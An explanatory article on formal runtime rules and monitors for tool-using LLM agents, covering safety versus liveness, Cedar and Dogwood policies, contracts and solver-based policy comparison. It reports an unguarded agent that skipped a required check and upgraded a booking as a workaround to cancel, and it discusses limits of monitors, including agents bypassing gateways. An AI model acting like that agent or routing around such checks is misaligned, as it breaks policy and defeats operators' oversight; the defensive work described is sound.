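# Specifying machine-checkable correctness properties for AI agents

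## What it means to check an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software functions that might look up a booking, move money or delete a file. Some of these calls are hard to undo, so researchers have begun to write rules that a program can check, which lets the program stop a forbidden call before it runs. The methods come from formal verification, the field of computer science that proves or mechanically checks that hardware and software meet a stated requirement. Work on agents is recent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies published from 2022 onwards, selected from a search of six databases. It divides the job into specification (turning what people require into a formal statement), verification (deciding whether the agent's actions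 satisfy that statement) and enforcement (what happens when they do not).

### Why tool calls and not reasoning

The airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) show how the loop runs. They test customer-service agents and come from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench. The model receives a written policy and a message from a simulated customer. At each turn it produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, but not both. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool on the airline's database and adds the result to the model's input for its next turn. The airline agent has six tools that change the database and six that only read it.

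A tool call consists of a name, named arguments of declared types and, once the tool has run, a result. A program can therefore check whether a call such as `cancel("RES123")` appears in the record. The model's reasoning has no fixed structure, and its wording changes from run to run. For this reason *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) rejects text matching as too fragile and checks the order of the calls, for example that a handover to a "greeting" agent leads to a call to `say_hello` and then immediately to a handover back. In ten runs of a tutorial weather assistant with a strong model, every such check passed. With a small model in two of the three agents, some runs failed, mostly because calls came in the wrong order. The same checks worked for both models, though only in a toy system.

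Checking tool calls also makes sense in principle. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning has external effects only through the tool calls it issues, so checking those calls covers the irreversible actions, whatever led up to them. But it does not cover everything a customer might complain about. If an agent promises a refund in a message and never issues one, it has made no forbidden call. A rule can catch the promise only if the designer also records messages as events.

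Software has long checked that a call is well formed, with the right arguments of the right types. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) separates this from checking whether the call is permitted. Permission may depend on the state of the database, earlier calls, or what the customer has approved.

### The airline example

A customer writes: "Cancel reservation RES123." The example comes from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, who built a system for planning and monitoring agents, and it has two written rules:

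- The flown rule: before cancelling, the agent must confirm that the customer has not yet flown any flight in the reservation.
- The 24-hour rule: the agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking.

The benchmark's real policy also allows cancellation if the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The two-rule version is enough for most purposes.

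Here are two runs, with shortened tool names.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_reservation("RES123")` → booking details | `get_reservation("RES123")` → booking details |
| 2 | `no_flown("RES123")` → true | `hours_since_booking("RES123")` → 12 |
| 3 | `hours_since_booking("RES123")` → 12 | `cancel("RES123")` → cancelled |
| 4 | `cancel("RES123")` → cancelled | |

Each column is a trace, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. Run A obeys both rules. Run B breaks the flown rule, and nothing in the airline's software prevents it. According to the policy text, the cancellation tool does not check the cancellation rules.

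A formal rule is a rule in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can decide whether a trace satisfies it. He and colleagues write the flown rule roughly like this:

∀c : cancel. ∃c′ : no_flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

For every cancellation *c*, there must be an earlier (≺) call *c′* to the flown check that concerns the same reservation and returned "true". If the rule didn't require the reservations to match, the agent could check one and cancel another, and if it didn't require "true", the agent could cancel after a check that returned "false". An agent's specification is the full set of such rules.

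Some rules concern one call at a time. A precondition is a condition on a call's arguments that must hold before the tool runs, such as the reservation identifier being valid. A postcondition is a condition on the result, such as the returned reservation having the status "cancelled". Together, they make up the tool's contract. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of every trace, such as "each cancellation so far has a passing flown check before it".

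No condition on the arguments of `cancel` can express the flown rule, because runs A and B make identical cancelling calls and differ only in their history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about attacks, where an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent through a harmful sequence in which each call looks ordinary. Designers choose how much history a rule can use, usually a session, which is the group of related calls that the checker keeps together.

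The 24-hour rule is different because the reservation record includes the booking time, so a checker that can read the record needs no history. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that tried to cancel reservation SI5UKW. The checker blocked the call after reading a few typed fields, which showed a basic economy fare, no insurance, a booking date well outside the 24-hour window, and no cancellation by the airline. Whether a rule is "about history" therefore depends partly on what data the checker can read.

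### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort properties of traces into two kinds, safety and liveness, and a property's kind determines what a checker can do about it. Leslie Lamport first described the two kinds in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

A safety property says that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run that satisfies it. Both airline rules are safety properties. By step 3 of run B, the agent has cancelled without a check, and no later call can put a check before the cancellation. The term applies regardless of how much harm a violation would do, so "never look up the same reservation twice" is also a safety property.

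A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. Suppose the airline adds a third rule that every cancellation must eventually lead to a refund. An agent that has cancelled but not yet refunded has not broken this rule, because it may still issue the refund in a later call.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A mixed requirement, such as "check the flown status, and cancel nothing before you have", therefore splits into a safety property, that the agent cancels nothing before checking, and a liveness property, that it eventually checks.

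An agent's session ends, so Xiao and colleagues use a logic for finite traces rather than infinite ones. In this logic, an unmet duty to refund stays pending while the session is open and becomes a failure only if the session closes without a refund.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor is a program outside the model that checks each proposed tool call against the formal rules and can block it. The basic result about what monitors can enforce predates language-model agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break the policy.

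1. The mechanism has a single run to go on. It cannot compare that run with others the program might have produced, so the policy must be one that each run passes or fails on its own. This already excludes some well-known security policies. Whether information leaks from *x* to *y*, for example, depends on what *y* would have been in other runs.
2. The mechanism has no information about the future. Suppose the run so far is unacceptable as it stands, although some continuation would make it acceptable. The program might stop right there, so the mechanism has to reject the run now. An enforceable policy can therefore never have an acceptable run with an unacceptable beginning.
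3. If the mechanism rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Every unacceptable run must therefore have a finite beginning that is itself unacceptable.

Together, the last two steps imply that every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run, which is the definition of a safety property. With a liveness property, every finite beginning can still be continued into a satisfying run, so a monitor of this kind cannot enforce it. The only exception is the trivial property that every run satisfies.

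With the refund rule, for example, a monitor that blocks a proposed cancellation also blocks agents that would have issued the refund a moment later. If the monitor lets the cancellation through, halting the agent afterwards produces no refund. The monitor could also block every call except the refund once a cancellation has gone through. That is a safety property, and Schneider gives a very similar one for a seller who has taken a customer's money. But the agent, like the seller, can comply by simply stopping, so the refund may never be issued.

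Schneider's mechanism terminates the program, whereas monitors for agents usually block only the offending call and let the agent try something else. He and colleagues describe this for a case like run B. The monitor adds the proposed cancellation to the trace as a tentative entry, finds no earlier flown check for RES123, blocks the call and returns a message naming the missing step. The agent then calls `no_flown`, gets "true", and succeeds on its second attempt to cancel. Blocking single calls is far more useful than termination, but it does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies, as Schneider already noted for mechanisms that may either notify the program or halt it.

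Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the result to agents whose actions are irreversible and carry data. A gate that decides before each call, and never interferes with a compliant run, can enforce exactly those safety policies whose acceptable histories its memory can represent. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any question of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. Such a gate cannot enforce Ray's example rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton, a stronger kind of monitor, can enforce it by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. For the airline, this would mean holding the cancellation until the agent proposes the refund, which works only if the agent can continue without the result of the cancellation call.

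A monitor can also handle liveness rules by checking them at a different time. The monitor built by He and colleagues checks safety rules before each call and outstanding duties when the task ends. At that point it can report a missing refund, but it has no call left to block. Their system also examines the agent's plan in advance, when a missing step is still easy to add.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Never leave a customer waiting more than 24 hours" is a safety property because the agent breaks it at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. The 24-hour cancellation rule also mentions time, but a monitor can enforce it by blocking a tool call. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

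The result also requires an engineer to ensure that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that every relevant step passes through the monitor. An agent with both a cancellation tool and direct access to the database fails the last condition.

Restricting an agent to fewer possible runs never violates a safety property, so a monitor that blocks every call passes every test of a safety rule.

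### Four temporal operators

Rules over traces need a way to talk about order. Temporal logic supplies it with a handful of operators.

| Operator | Reading | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds at every step | Whenever the agent cancels, the booking is at most 24 hours old. |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step | After a cancellation, a refund comes at some point. |
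| *p* until *q* | *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds at every step before that | The agent cancels nothing until a flown check returns "true". |
| previously *p* | *p* held at some earlier step | When the agent cancels, a flown check on that reservation has already returned "true". |

With these, the flown rule becomes: always, if the agent cancels reservation *r*, then previously a flown check on *r* returned "true".

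The "until" version in the table is a different rule, because standard "until" requires its second half to happen. If a customer only asks about baggage, the agent has no reason to run a flown check, so the session would violate the "until" version even though nothing went wrong. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that mixes safety with liveness. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) builds the distinction into its rule language, where "Before" requires an earlier call only if the later one occurs, while "Seq" requires both.

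"Previously" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a matching event occurred at any earlier point, or that something held at the preceding relevant event. Sankar and colleagues have a separate operator for each meaning. Run A satisfies the flown rule on the first reading but fails it on the second, because the calculation of the booking's age comes between the check and the cancellation. If the rule's author has declared that calculation irrelevant, Run A satisfies the rule on both readings.

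### Want, policy, rule and tool

A monitor that reports no violations shows only that a trace satisfies some formulas. There can still be mismatches among what people want, the written policy, the formal rule, and what the tools actually do.

A run that He and colleagues recorded shows several of the gaps. A customer asked an unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent to cancel two reservations. The agent looked both up, upgraded one to business class, and cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. The benchmark's automatic scoring gave the run full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome. He and colleagues count the missing check as a violation and call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit.

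An airline would probably object to an agent upgrading a reservation just so that it can be cancelled, but the case that this breaks the written policy is weaker. The policy that Barres and colleagues print allows a cabin change on any reservation the customer has not started to fly, including basic economy, and it lets customers cancel business flights. No clause forbids upgrading in order to cancel. If that reading is correct, the policy does not capture what the airline wants, and even a perfect translation of it into logic would allow the workaround.

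The missing flown check is an example of the gap between policy and rule. Under the policy, the agent cannot cancel if the customer has already flown part of the trip. This is a condition on the world, but the formal rule requires an event in the trace. An agent that reads the flight dates and correctly concludes that the trip has not begun satisfies the condition but breaks the rule. Formal rules can also be too loose. Under the policy, insurance counts only if it covers the customer's reason, but any insured reservation satisfies the cancellation formula as He and colleagues list it. Other policy clauses have no formal counterpart. For example, the agent must obtain an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking, but a trace made up only of tool calls does not contain the customer's messages.

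The check also depends on the tools returning accurate results. If `no_flown` returned "true" for a half-flown trip, run A would satisfy every formula and still be wrong. He and colleagues state this assumption: their proofs hold if the contracts describe the tools accurately. Their monitor aborts the run when a result violates a postcondition, which catches a cancellation that did not take effect but not a plausible wrong answer. Schneider raised a related worry that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has found every way of sending a message, including those buried deep in the system. Sankar and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to the specification that people have reviewed and to observations that match the real database.

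### Five approaches and three disputes

People who write rules for agents have taken five main approaches, and each would handle the airline differently.

- Rules on single calls test the name and arguments of one call, for instance that the reason for cancelling is on an approved list.
- Rules over the history of calls express the flown rule directly.
- Rules on data flow track where a value came from, for instance that a refund amount derives from the reservation and not from the model's guess.
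- Verification in advance takes the agent's whole plan and rejects it before the first call if any path cancels without a flown check.
- Plain-language rules skip the formula: a second model reads the policy and the proposed call and gives a verdict.

Their advocates disagree on three questions. The first is whether formal rules match what people meant. Dantas and colleagues report one benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of model-written translations into a planning language were semantically correct. The second is which errors appear only when the rules run against real tools and customers. The third is how much the rules reduce the work agents complete. Answering that requires two measures. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no formal rule, and utility is the share in which the user's goal is reached, whether or not the agent broke a rule. Run B reached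 the user's goal but broke a rule, so it counts towards utility and against conformance. An agent that hands every customer to a human colleague can score high on conformance and low on utility.

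## Rules on a single tool call

The simplest formal rules apply to a single proposed call. Such a rule takes the tool's name, its arguments and the identity of the person the agent works for, and returns a verdict. The monitor needs no record of the agent's earlier actions.

The case for rules on a single tool call is strong, even if they may look inadequate after the flown rule. A model can misread its task or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's result, and nobody can predict when. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that engineers should treat the model as untrusted and place the control where its output becomes a tool call. Instructions in the prompt are weaker because injected text can override them. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they are scattered over many services and hard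 to audit. A fixed workflow removes most of the reason for using a model, and people who must approve every step get tired and stop reading what they approve.

Another advantage of a rule on a single call, among controls outside the agent, is that identical requests always get identical answers. A rule that blocks a $5,000 refund on the first call also blocks it on the fortieth, whatever the model has read in between. To find out why the monitor refused a refund last March, an auditor can rerun the decision with only the request and the rules in force that day. Engineers can run twenty copies of the monitor without synchronising them, and a restart loses nothing. Because the rule is just a condition on a few variables, a program can also check it for every possible request at once, which no set of test cases can do.

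### Cedar and AgentCore Policy

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. An agent's calls to remote tools pass through the AgentCore gateway, where a component named AgentCore Policy checks each call against rules written in Cedar. Cedar is an open-source language that AWS designed for specifying who is authorized to do what.

A Cedar rule has a principal (who is asking), an action (here, the tool) and a resource (here, the gateway). It can add conditions on the context, which includes the call's arguments. Suppose the airline lets its agent send travel vouchers. A complete rule could look like this:

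```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendVoucher",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("tier") &&
  principal.getTag("tier") == "Gold" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
}
unless {
  context.input.reason == "weather"
};
```

A compliance officer who doesn't program can probably understand a rule such as "The agent may send a Gold customer a voucher of up to $200, except for weather delays."

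The rule checks the customer's tier, which comes from a login token the model cannot alter, and the amount and reason, which the model supplies. It caps the amount but cannot verify that the airline owes this customer anything, so a $200 voucher for a flight that left on time passes if the agent enters some other reason.

Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which have the same shape. The gateway denies any request that no `permit` covers, a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, and the order of the rules makes no difference. A whole rule set therefore amounts to one formula. For a request *q*, with permit conditions *P* and forbid conditions *F*:

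allow(*q*) = (*P*₁(*q*) ∨ … ∨ *P*ₘ(*q*)) ∧ ¬(*F*₁(*q*) ∨ … ∨ *F*ₙ(*q*))

If the airline adds a new tool tomorrow, the agent cannot use it until somebody writes a `permit` that covers it.

"Identical requests" must also have the same context, which can include the current time. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, so the same refund can pass one day and fail the next. A more serious weakness of the example is that the model supplies the order date as an argument of the call, so an agent that enters a recent date by mistake gets past the rule. The airline's 24-hour rule would have the same weakness if the agent supplied the booking time, so the gateway would have to read that time from the reservation record.

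The gateway also applies the rules before the agent proposes a call. When the agent requests a list of its tools, the gateway evaluates the rules using the customer and the tool, and leaves the arguments open. For a Silver customer, the voucher rule is false at every amount. If no other rule permits vouchers, the gateway omits `SendVoucher` from the list the model receives.

### Responses other than refusal

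Cedar can only allow or deny a tool call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) also lets the rule writer choose what happens next. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more predicates, all of which must hold) and an enforcement action. In the motivating example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user regularly sends money to a son named Bob, but a new colleague might also be called Bob. The rule fires before any transfer and makes the agent get the user's confirmation if the recipient is not a verified family member.

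In the same syntax, the airline could require confirmation of cancellations that cost the customer money:

```
rule @confirm_cancellation
trigger cancel
check !is_fully_refundable
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This goes some way towards the policy clause about the customer's explicit "yes", because the enforcement step itself obtains one.

Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make a model re-examine the plan. The last option loses some of the appeal of single-call rules because the outcome depends on a model's judgement. The trigger is still deterministic, but two identical calls may have different outcomes.

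AgentSpec also has the opposite default from AgentCore. It allows any call that activates no rule, so a dangerous tool stays available if the author forgets to write a rule for it. AgentCore's Cedar policies deny any call that they don't explicitly permit. An author may therefore block a harmless tool by mistake, but someone will soon report the problem. Denying by default seems much better for irreversible actions.

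Most of the checking happens in the predicates. Wang and colleagues give examples from several fields, such as `is_destructive_cmd` for a shell command like `rm`, or `is_fragile_object` for a household robot about to throw something. The rule contains only the predicate's name, and separate code works out which Bob the user meant. A program that analyses the rules can therefore treat `is_to_family_member` only as an unknown that is either true or false. The predicate's code may also look beyond the current call, since Wang and colleagues define safety over the agent's run so far together with its next action, but the transfer rule itself does not use the earlier run.

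### Contracts and trusted state

Cedar and the AgentSpec transfer rule both check a call before the tool runs. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also checks the tool's result. It keeps a trusted state, a typed table of facts such as `location: "New York"`, and gives each tool a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. The tool is available only if the state satisfies the precondition. The postcondition tests the state and the tool's result together. If the result passes, ToolGate writes it into the state. Otherwise, ToolGate discards the result and leaves the state unchanged.

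One of their worked runs starts with a user asking about today's weather in New York.

1. The state contains a location, so the first weather tool's precondition, that a location exists, holds.
2. The tool returns a temperature of 72 and "sunny".
3. The postcondition also requires a humidity value. The result has none, so ToolGate rejects it and marks the tool as failed.
4. A second weather tool has the same precondition. It returns a humidity of 65 along with the rest, passes, and its result enters the state.

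The rejected result would have answered the question, but the contract enforced a format, which led to one more call. In the other example, a search for machine-learning tutorials, the postcondition only requires every video to have a title and an address, so a list of cooking videos would have passed.

An extra call does little harm when the tool only reads, but discarding the result of a tool that changes something does not undo the change. If `cancel` removed a booking but returned a malformed reply, the trusted state would still show the booking as active. ToolGate's published algorithm then tries the next suitable tool, which for refunds could mean paying twice. The monitor that He and colleagues built for the airline tasks aborts the run when a postcondition fails, which is clumsier but safer here.

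Liu and colleagues prove that every run is safe if the contracts are sound and the initial state is consistent. A step counts as safe if, whenever ToolGate accepts a result, the postcondition holds and the state changes accordingly. This is true by construction, because ToolGate accepts a result only if the postcondition holds. The substantive requirement is that each contract is sound, meaning that any result it accepts leaves the state well typed and consistent. Somebody has to establish this for every tool, and even a consistent state can be wrong about the world.

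The checks helped agents finish tasks. MCP-Universe is a benchmark that uses real tool servers. On three groups of its tasks, GPT-5.2's average success was 57.0 percent with both checks, 52.5 percent without preconditions, 46.2 percent without postconditions and 37.6 percent with neither. The three groups contain 118 tasks, so the effect of preconditions amounts to roughly five tasks, and I trust the larger effect of postconditions more.

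On the same benchmark, ToolGate rejected 29.4 percent of all attempted calls, 17.6 percent before they ran and 11.8 percent afterwards. The largest group, 8.4 percent, had invented values such as file identifiers that did not exist. Another 6.3 percent came back empty although the tool had reported success. Only 4.1 percent lacked a necessary earlier step. Most of the rejected calls would therefore have been wrong in any order, which is encouraging for single-call rules, although these tasks had no written policy like the airline's. The figure for invented values is a little puzzling because, as Liu and colleagues define it, a precondition tests only the state, and their algorithm runs it before the model has produced any arguments. Presumably the implementation tests the arguments as well.

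### Comparing two rule sets with a solver

People are bad at predicting what a change to a rule set will do, but an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can work it out. The solver takes a formula, which can include numbers and text as well as true/false values, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The open-source toolkit in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* translates Cedar rules into such formulas and passes them to a solver such as cvc5.

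AWS gives the example of a retailer whose agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An administrator adds a condition to the exception, which now applies only if the order also exceeds 200 units. Adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. Let *n* be the number of units, and let *L* mean that the order includes a limited-edition product:

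- old(*n*, *L*) = *n* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*
- new(*n*, *L*) = *n* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *n* > 200)

To find out whether the new rule allows anything that the old one forbade, the solver looks for values that satisfy new ∧ ¬old.

1. The old rule forbids a request if *n* < 50 or *L* is true.
2. The new rule requires *n* ≥ 50, so *L* must be true.
3. With *L* true, the new rule allows the request only if *n* ≤ 200.
4. This leaves limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units. Any of them is a counterexample, and AWS's is an order of 73 units.

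The administrator has loosened the rule. Three sensible-looking tests would have missed the change, because an ordinary order of 40 units, an ordinary order of 60 and a limited-edition order of 250 each get the same answer under both versions.

The solver then runs the query in the other direction, old ∧ ¬new. The old rule requires *n* ≥ 50 and no limited-edition product. The new rule forbids a request only if *n* < 50 or the order does include one. No request meets both descriptions, so the new rule still allows everything the old one did. Two such queries are enough to classify any change:

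| Does the new set allow something the old set forbade? | Does the new set forbid something the old set allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

Changes meant only to tidy up the rules can also alter what they allow. In an AWS example, users of a photo application may view photos they own and any public image file. A developer splits this rule into a `permit` for owners, a `permit` for image files and a `forbid` for private files. The original formula is owner ∨ (image ∧ ¬private), but the new one is (owner ∨ image) ∧ ¬private, because a `forbid` overrides every `permit`. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into an `unless` clause on the image rule makes the new set equivalent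 to the original.

A solver can also find mistakes in a single rule set. In AWS's examples, one rule requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, so it can never allow anything. Another accepts orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100, which covers every order. A third allows Gold customers refunds under $100, but a `forbid` blocks their refunds under $500. The checks don't require a description of the author's intent, since people rarely mean to write a rule that has no effect. AgentCore runs these checks when an administrator attaches rules to a gateway and rejects the change if it finds an error.

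NVIDIA's OpenShell is a runtime that confines agents to sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, its policy prover uses a solver to compare an agent's permissions with a boundary that the operator has set. The prover checks the formula granted ∧ ¬boundary, and either establishes that the permissions stay inside the boundary or returns a concrete action that goes beyond it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces this kind of containment query with Z3, another SMT solver, as a way to review permission changes in long-running agents.

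Suppose the airline's boundary lets an agent read reservations but not change them. The operator's policy grants only reads, but the booking service's default settings also grant writes. The prover also counts access granted by service providers, so it could return "change reservation RES123" as an action that the agent's permissions allow but the boundary excludes. A fixed boundary suits an agent whose permissions grow as it works, because each small extension might look acceptable compared with the previous version, while the boundary stays where the operator set it.

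An algorithm can always determine whether one set of Cedar rules allows more than another. This comparison is decidable only because Cedar is so limited, with no loops and nothing stored between requests. No algorithm can do the same in general for rules written in an ordinary programming language. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable comparison as a reason NVIDIA adopted Cedar.

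### What such a proof covers

A containment proof covers every request the model could make. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the model as an oracle that may produce any well-typed action, and requires the layer around it to enforce the boundary for each one. The guarantee therefore still holds if the model is replaced, a prompt injection succeeds, or the model is actively trying to escape. This assurance, which testing an agent's behaviour cannot give, is probably the best argument for the approach.

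AWS has also used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Cedar's translation from rules to formulas is correct. If the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every request (soundness), and if it reports a violation, some request violates the property (completeness), so administrators get no false alarms.

These results apply to requests as AgentCore models them, and AgentCore derives its model from the tools' descriptions. If the airline's `update_booking` tool accepts an argument that its description leaves out, a proof about the described arguments does not cover the missing one. And if `update_booking` deletes a reservation when the passenger list is empty, a proof that the agent can never call `delete_booking` does not show that it can never delete a reservation.

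The calls must also pass through the checkpoint. AgentCore's rules apply to tool traffic that goes through its gateway, and an agent that can write and run its own program may reach the booking system another way. NVIDIA deals with this by controlling file and network access from the operating system's kernel, and these controls still apply when the agent runs generated code or starts other processes.

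A comparison also doesn't show which rule set people wanted. A result of "more permissive" indicates a mistake if the administrator meant to tighten the discount rule, but it confirms the change if the goal was to loosen it. An operator's boundary is a better reference point than last week's rules, but someone has to write that boundary too and could get it wrong.

### Why the flown rule does not fit

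Rules on a single call are attractive because they give the same answer to the same request. This also means that any such rule, however elaborate, gives the same verdict on runs A and B, which make the same cancelling call. "Allow" lets run B cancel without a check, and "deny" blocks run A, which did everything right.

A rule on a single tool call also cannot limit a total. The voucher rule caps each voucher at $200, so an agent can send one customer five $200 vouchers and every call will pass.

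An obvious repair is to give `cancel` an extra argument, `flown_confirmed`, and require it to be true. But the model fills in the arguments, and an agent that skipped the check can still write "true". The information has to come from a component that the model does not control. The gateway could keep a list of the reservations that have passed a flown check in the current session and add it to the context of each request. The Cedar rule is then short:

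```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CancelReservation",
  resource
)
when {
  context.session.flownChecksPassed
    .contains(context.input.reservationId)
};
```

Now the requests in runs A and B differ, because the list contains RES123 in one and is empty in the other. The rule still looks at a single request, but the list carries information from earlier calls. If the gateway stored only a yes or no, the agent could check one reservation and cancel another. If it added a reservation to the list after any check, whatever the result, the rule would allow the agent to cancel partly flown trips. A solver can prove that the rule never allows a cancellation without an entry in the list, but it cannot prove that the entries are right, because it treats the list as an input.

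ToolGate's trusted state could serve the same purpose by storing the result of the flown check as a fact that the precondition of `cancel` requires. An AgentSpec predicate that looks up earlier calls could too. Alternatively, the flown check could return a signed receipt for the agent to attach to its cancellation, much as the login token carries the customer's tier. The call would then include the record, but some component would still have to issue the receipt and verify the signature.

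AWS and NVIDIA, whose tools depend on analysing single requests, are both moving toward rules that span more than one request. *AWS Dogwood* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an AWS system that adds stateful authorization for agents, and Raman lists a path to temporal policies among NVIDIA's reasons for choosing Cedar.

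## Rules over the history of calls

The gateway can enforce the flown rule if each request includes a list of the flown checks that have passed. But the airline would also need a running total for vouchers, a record of unused approvals for refunds, and a clock for every rule with a time limit. An engineer would have to write and test the code that maintains each one. Alternatively, the rules could be written in a language that lets them refer directly to earlier calls, with the policy engine keeping the record.

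The argument for such a language is that the rules organisations want are usually about the sequence of calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* gives the typical examples that an agent must get approval before acting, keep a running total under a limit, and contact nobody outside the company after reading confidential data. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that looks up one customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number, and another that places a series of orders, each just under the approval threshold. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) adds an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

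Ordinary software rarely needs rules like these because its code fixes the order of the steps. A booking website can show the "cancel" button only after it has checked the flights. An agent chooses its own order at run time. The airline could make the cancellation tool check whether a flight has been flown, and this may be the better solution for that rule. The same approach doesn't work for the rule about confidential data, because the file store has no record of the agent's emails and the mail server has no record of the files the agent read, so only a component with access to both calls can connect them.

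### Kinds of rule

Most practical rules over history resemble one of the worked examples in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. In the table below, A, B and C are tools and *w* is a length of time. A request is the agent's proposal to call a tool, and a response is a successful result.

| Kind | Plain statement | Formal shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | A only after B | permit A when B occurred within *w* | The agent cancels a reservation only after a flown check. |
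| Freshness | A only on recent information from B | permit A when a B response occurred within a short *w* | The agent trades only on a price fetched in the last 30 seconds. |
| Single-use approval | One approval, one A | permit A when no A response has occurred since an approval within *w* | A supervisor's approval covers one refund. |
| Count limit | At most *n* calls of A | forbid A when the number of A requests within *w* exceeds *n* | The agent makes at most three transfers in five minutes. |
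| Cumulative budget | The total of A stays within a cap | forbid A when the sum of amounts in A requests within *w* exceeds the cap | A customer receives at most $500 in vouchers per session. |
| Cool-down | Wait between calls of A | forbid A when an A response occurred within *w* | The agent waits a minute between transfers. |
| Mutual exclusion | A or B, but not both | forbid A when a B request occurred within *w*, and forbid B when an A request did | The agent cannot approve and deny the same claim. |
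| Chain of steps | A, then B, then C | permit B when an A response occurred within *w*, and permit C when a B response did | The agent loads the client's profile, then the portfolio, then rebalances. |

The ban on outside contact after reading confidential data is half of a mutual exclusion, because it applies in only one order. The agent may send an email and then read the file, but it may not send an email after reading the file.

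A chain of ordering rules can be stricter than its author intended. Each rule applies to every call of the tool it restricts, so an agent that only needs to show a customer the transaction history may have to fetch the account balance first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* notes this effect in its own rule language, where combining two "Before" rules restricts the middle step even when the agent never takes the last one.

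AWS also shows how to block transfers after the gateway has refused a balance lookup, and how to require at least two qualifying events before an action. The second kind of rule can require two approvals, but it cannot require them to come from different managers, because AgentCore's `count` counts events, not people. According to InfoQ, the open-source language also has an operator that counts distinct values.

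### Dogwood

Dogwood is the open-source language that AWS released in 2026 for rules of this kind. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The new part is a `temporal` block, whose conditions can refer to earlier events in the session. The flown rule looks like this, with the gateway's long identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Cancel",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"airline"
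)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"NoFlown"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.id: context.input.id,
      output.result: true
    }
};
```

The condition holds if a flown check on the same reservation returned "true" within the past hour. The airline must also permit `NoFlown` itself, because the gateway denies calls by default and records responses only for calls it lets through.

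For each tool, the gateway can record three kinds of event:

- A `request` event carries the arguments of a call that the gateway authorizes.
- A `response` event follows when the tool succeeds, and it carries both the arguments and the result.
- An `error` event follows when the gateway denies the call or the tool fails, and it carries only the arguments.

The history already includes the current request when the gateway evaluates a rule. A limit of three transfers therefore forbids a transfer when the count is greater than three. A cool-down has to match responses, because if it matched requests, every transfer would block itself. It is easy to choose the wrong kind of event, and InfoQ describes a spending cap that simultaneous transfers can exceed for this reason.

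Dogwood's interpreter works much like the list of flown checks. It turns each temporal condition into an extra field in the request's context, fills it in from the event history, and then uses Cedar to decide whether to allow the request. Rule authors no longer have to write the bookkeeping code.

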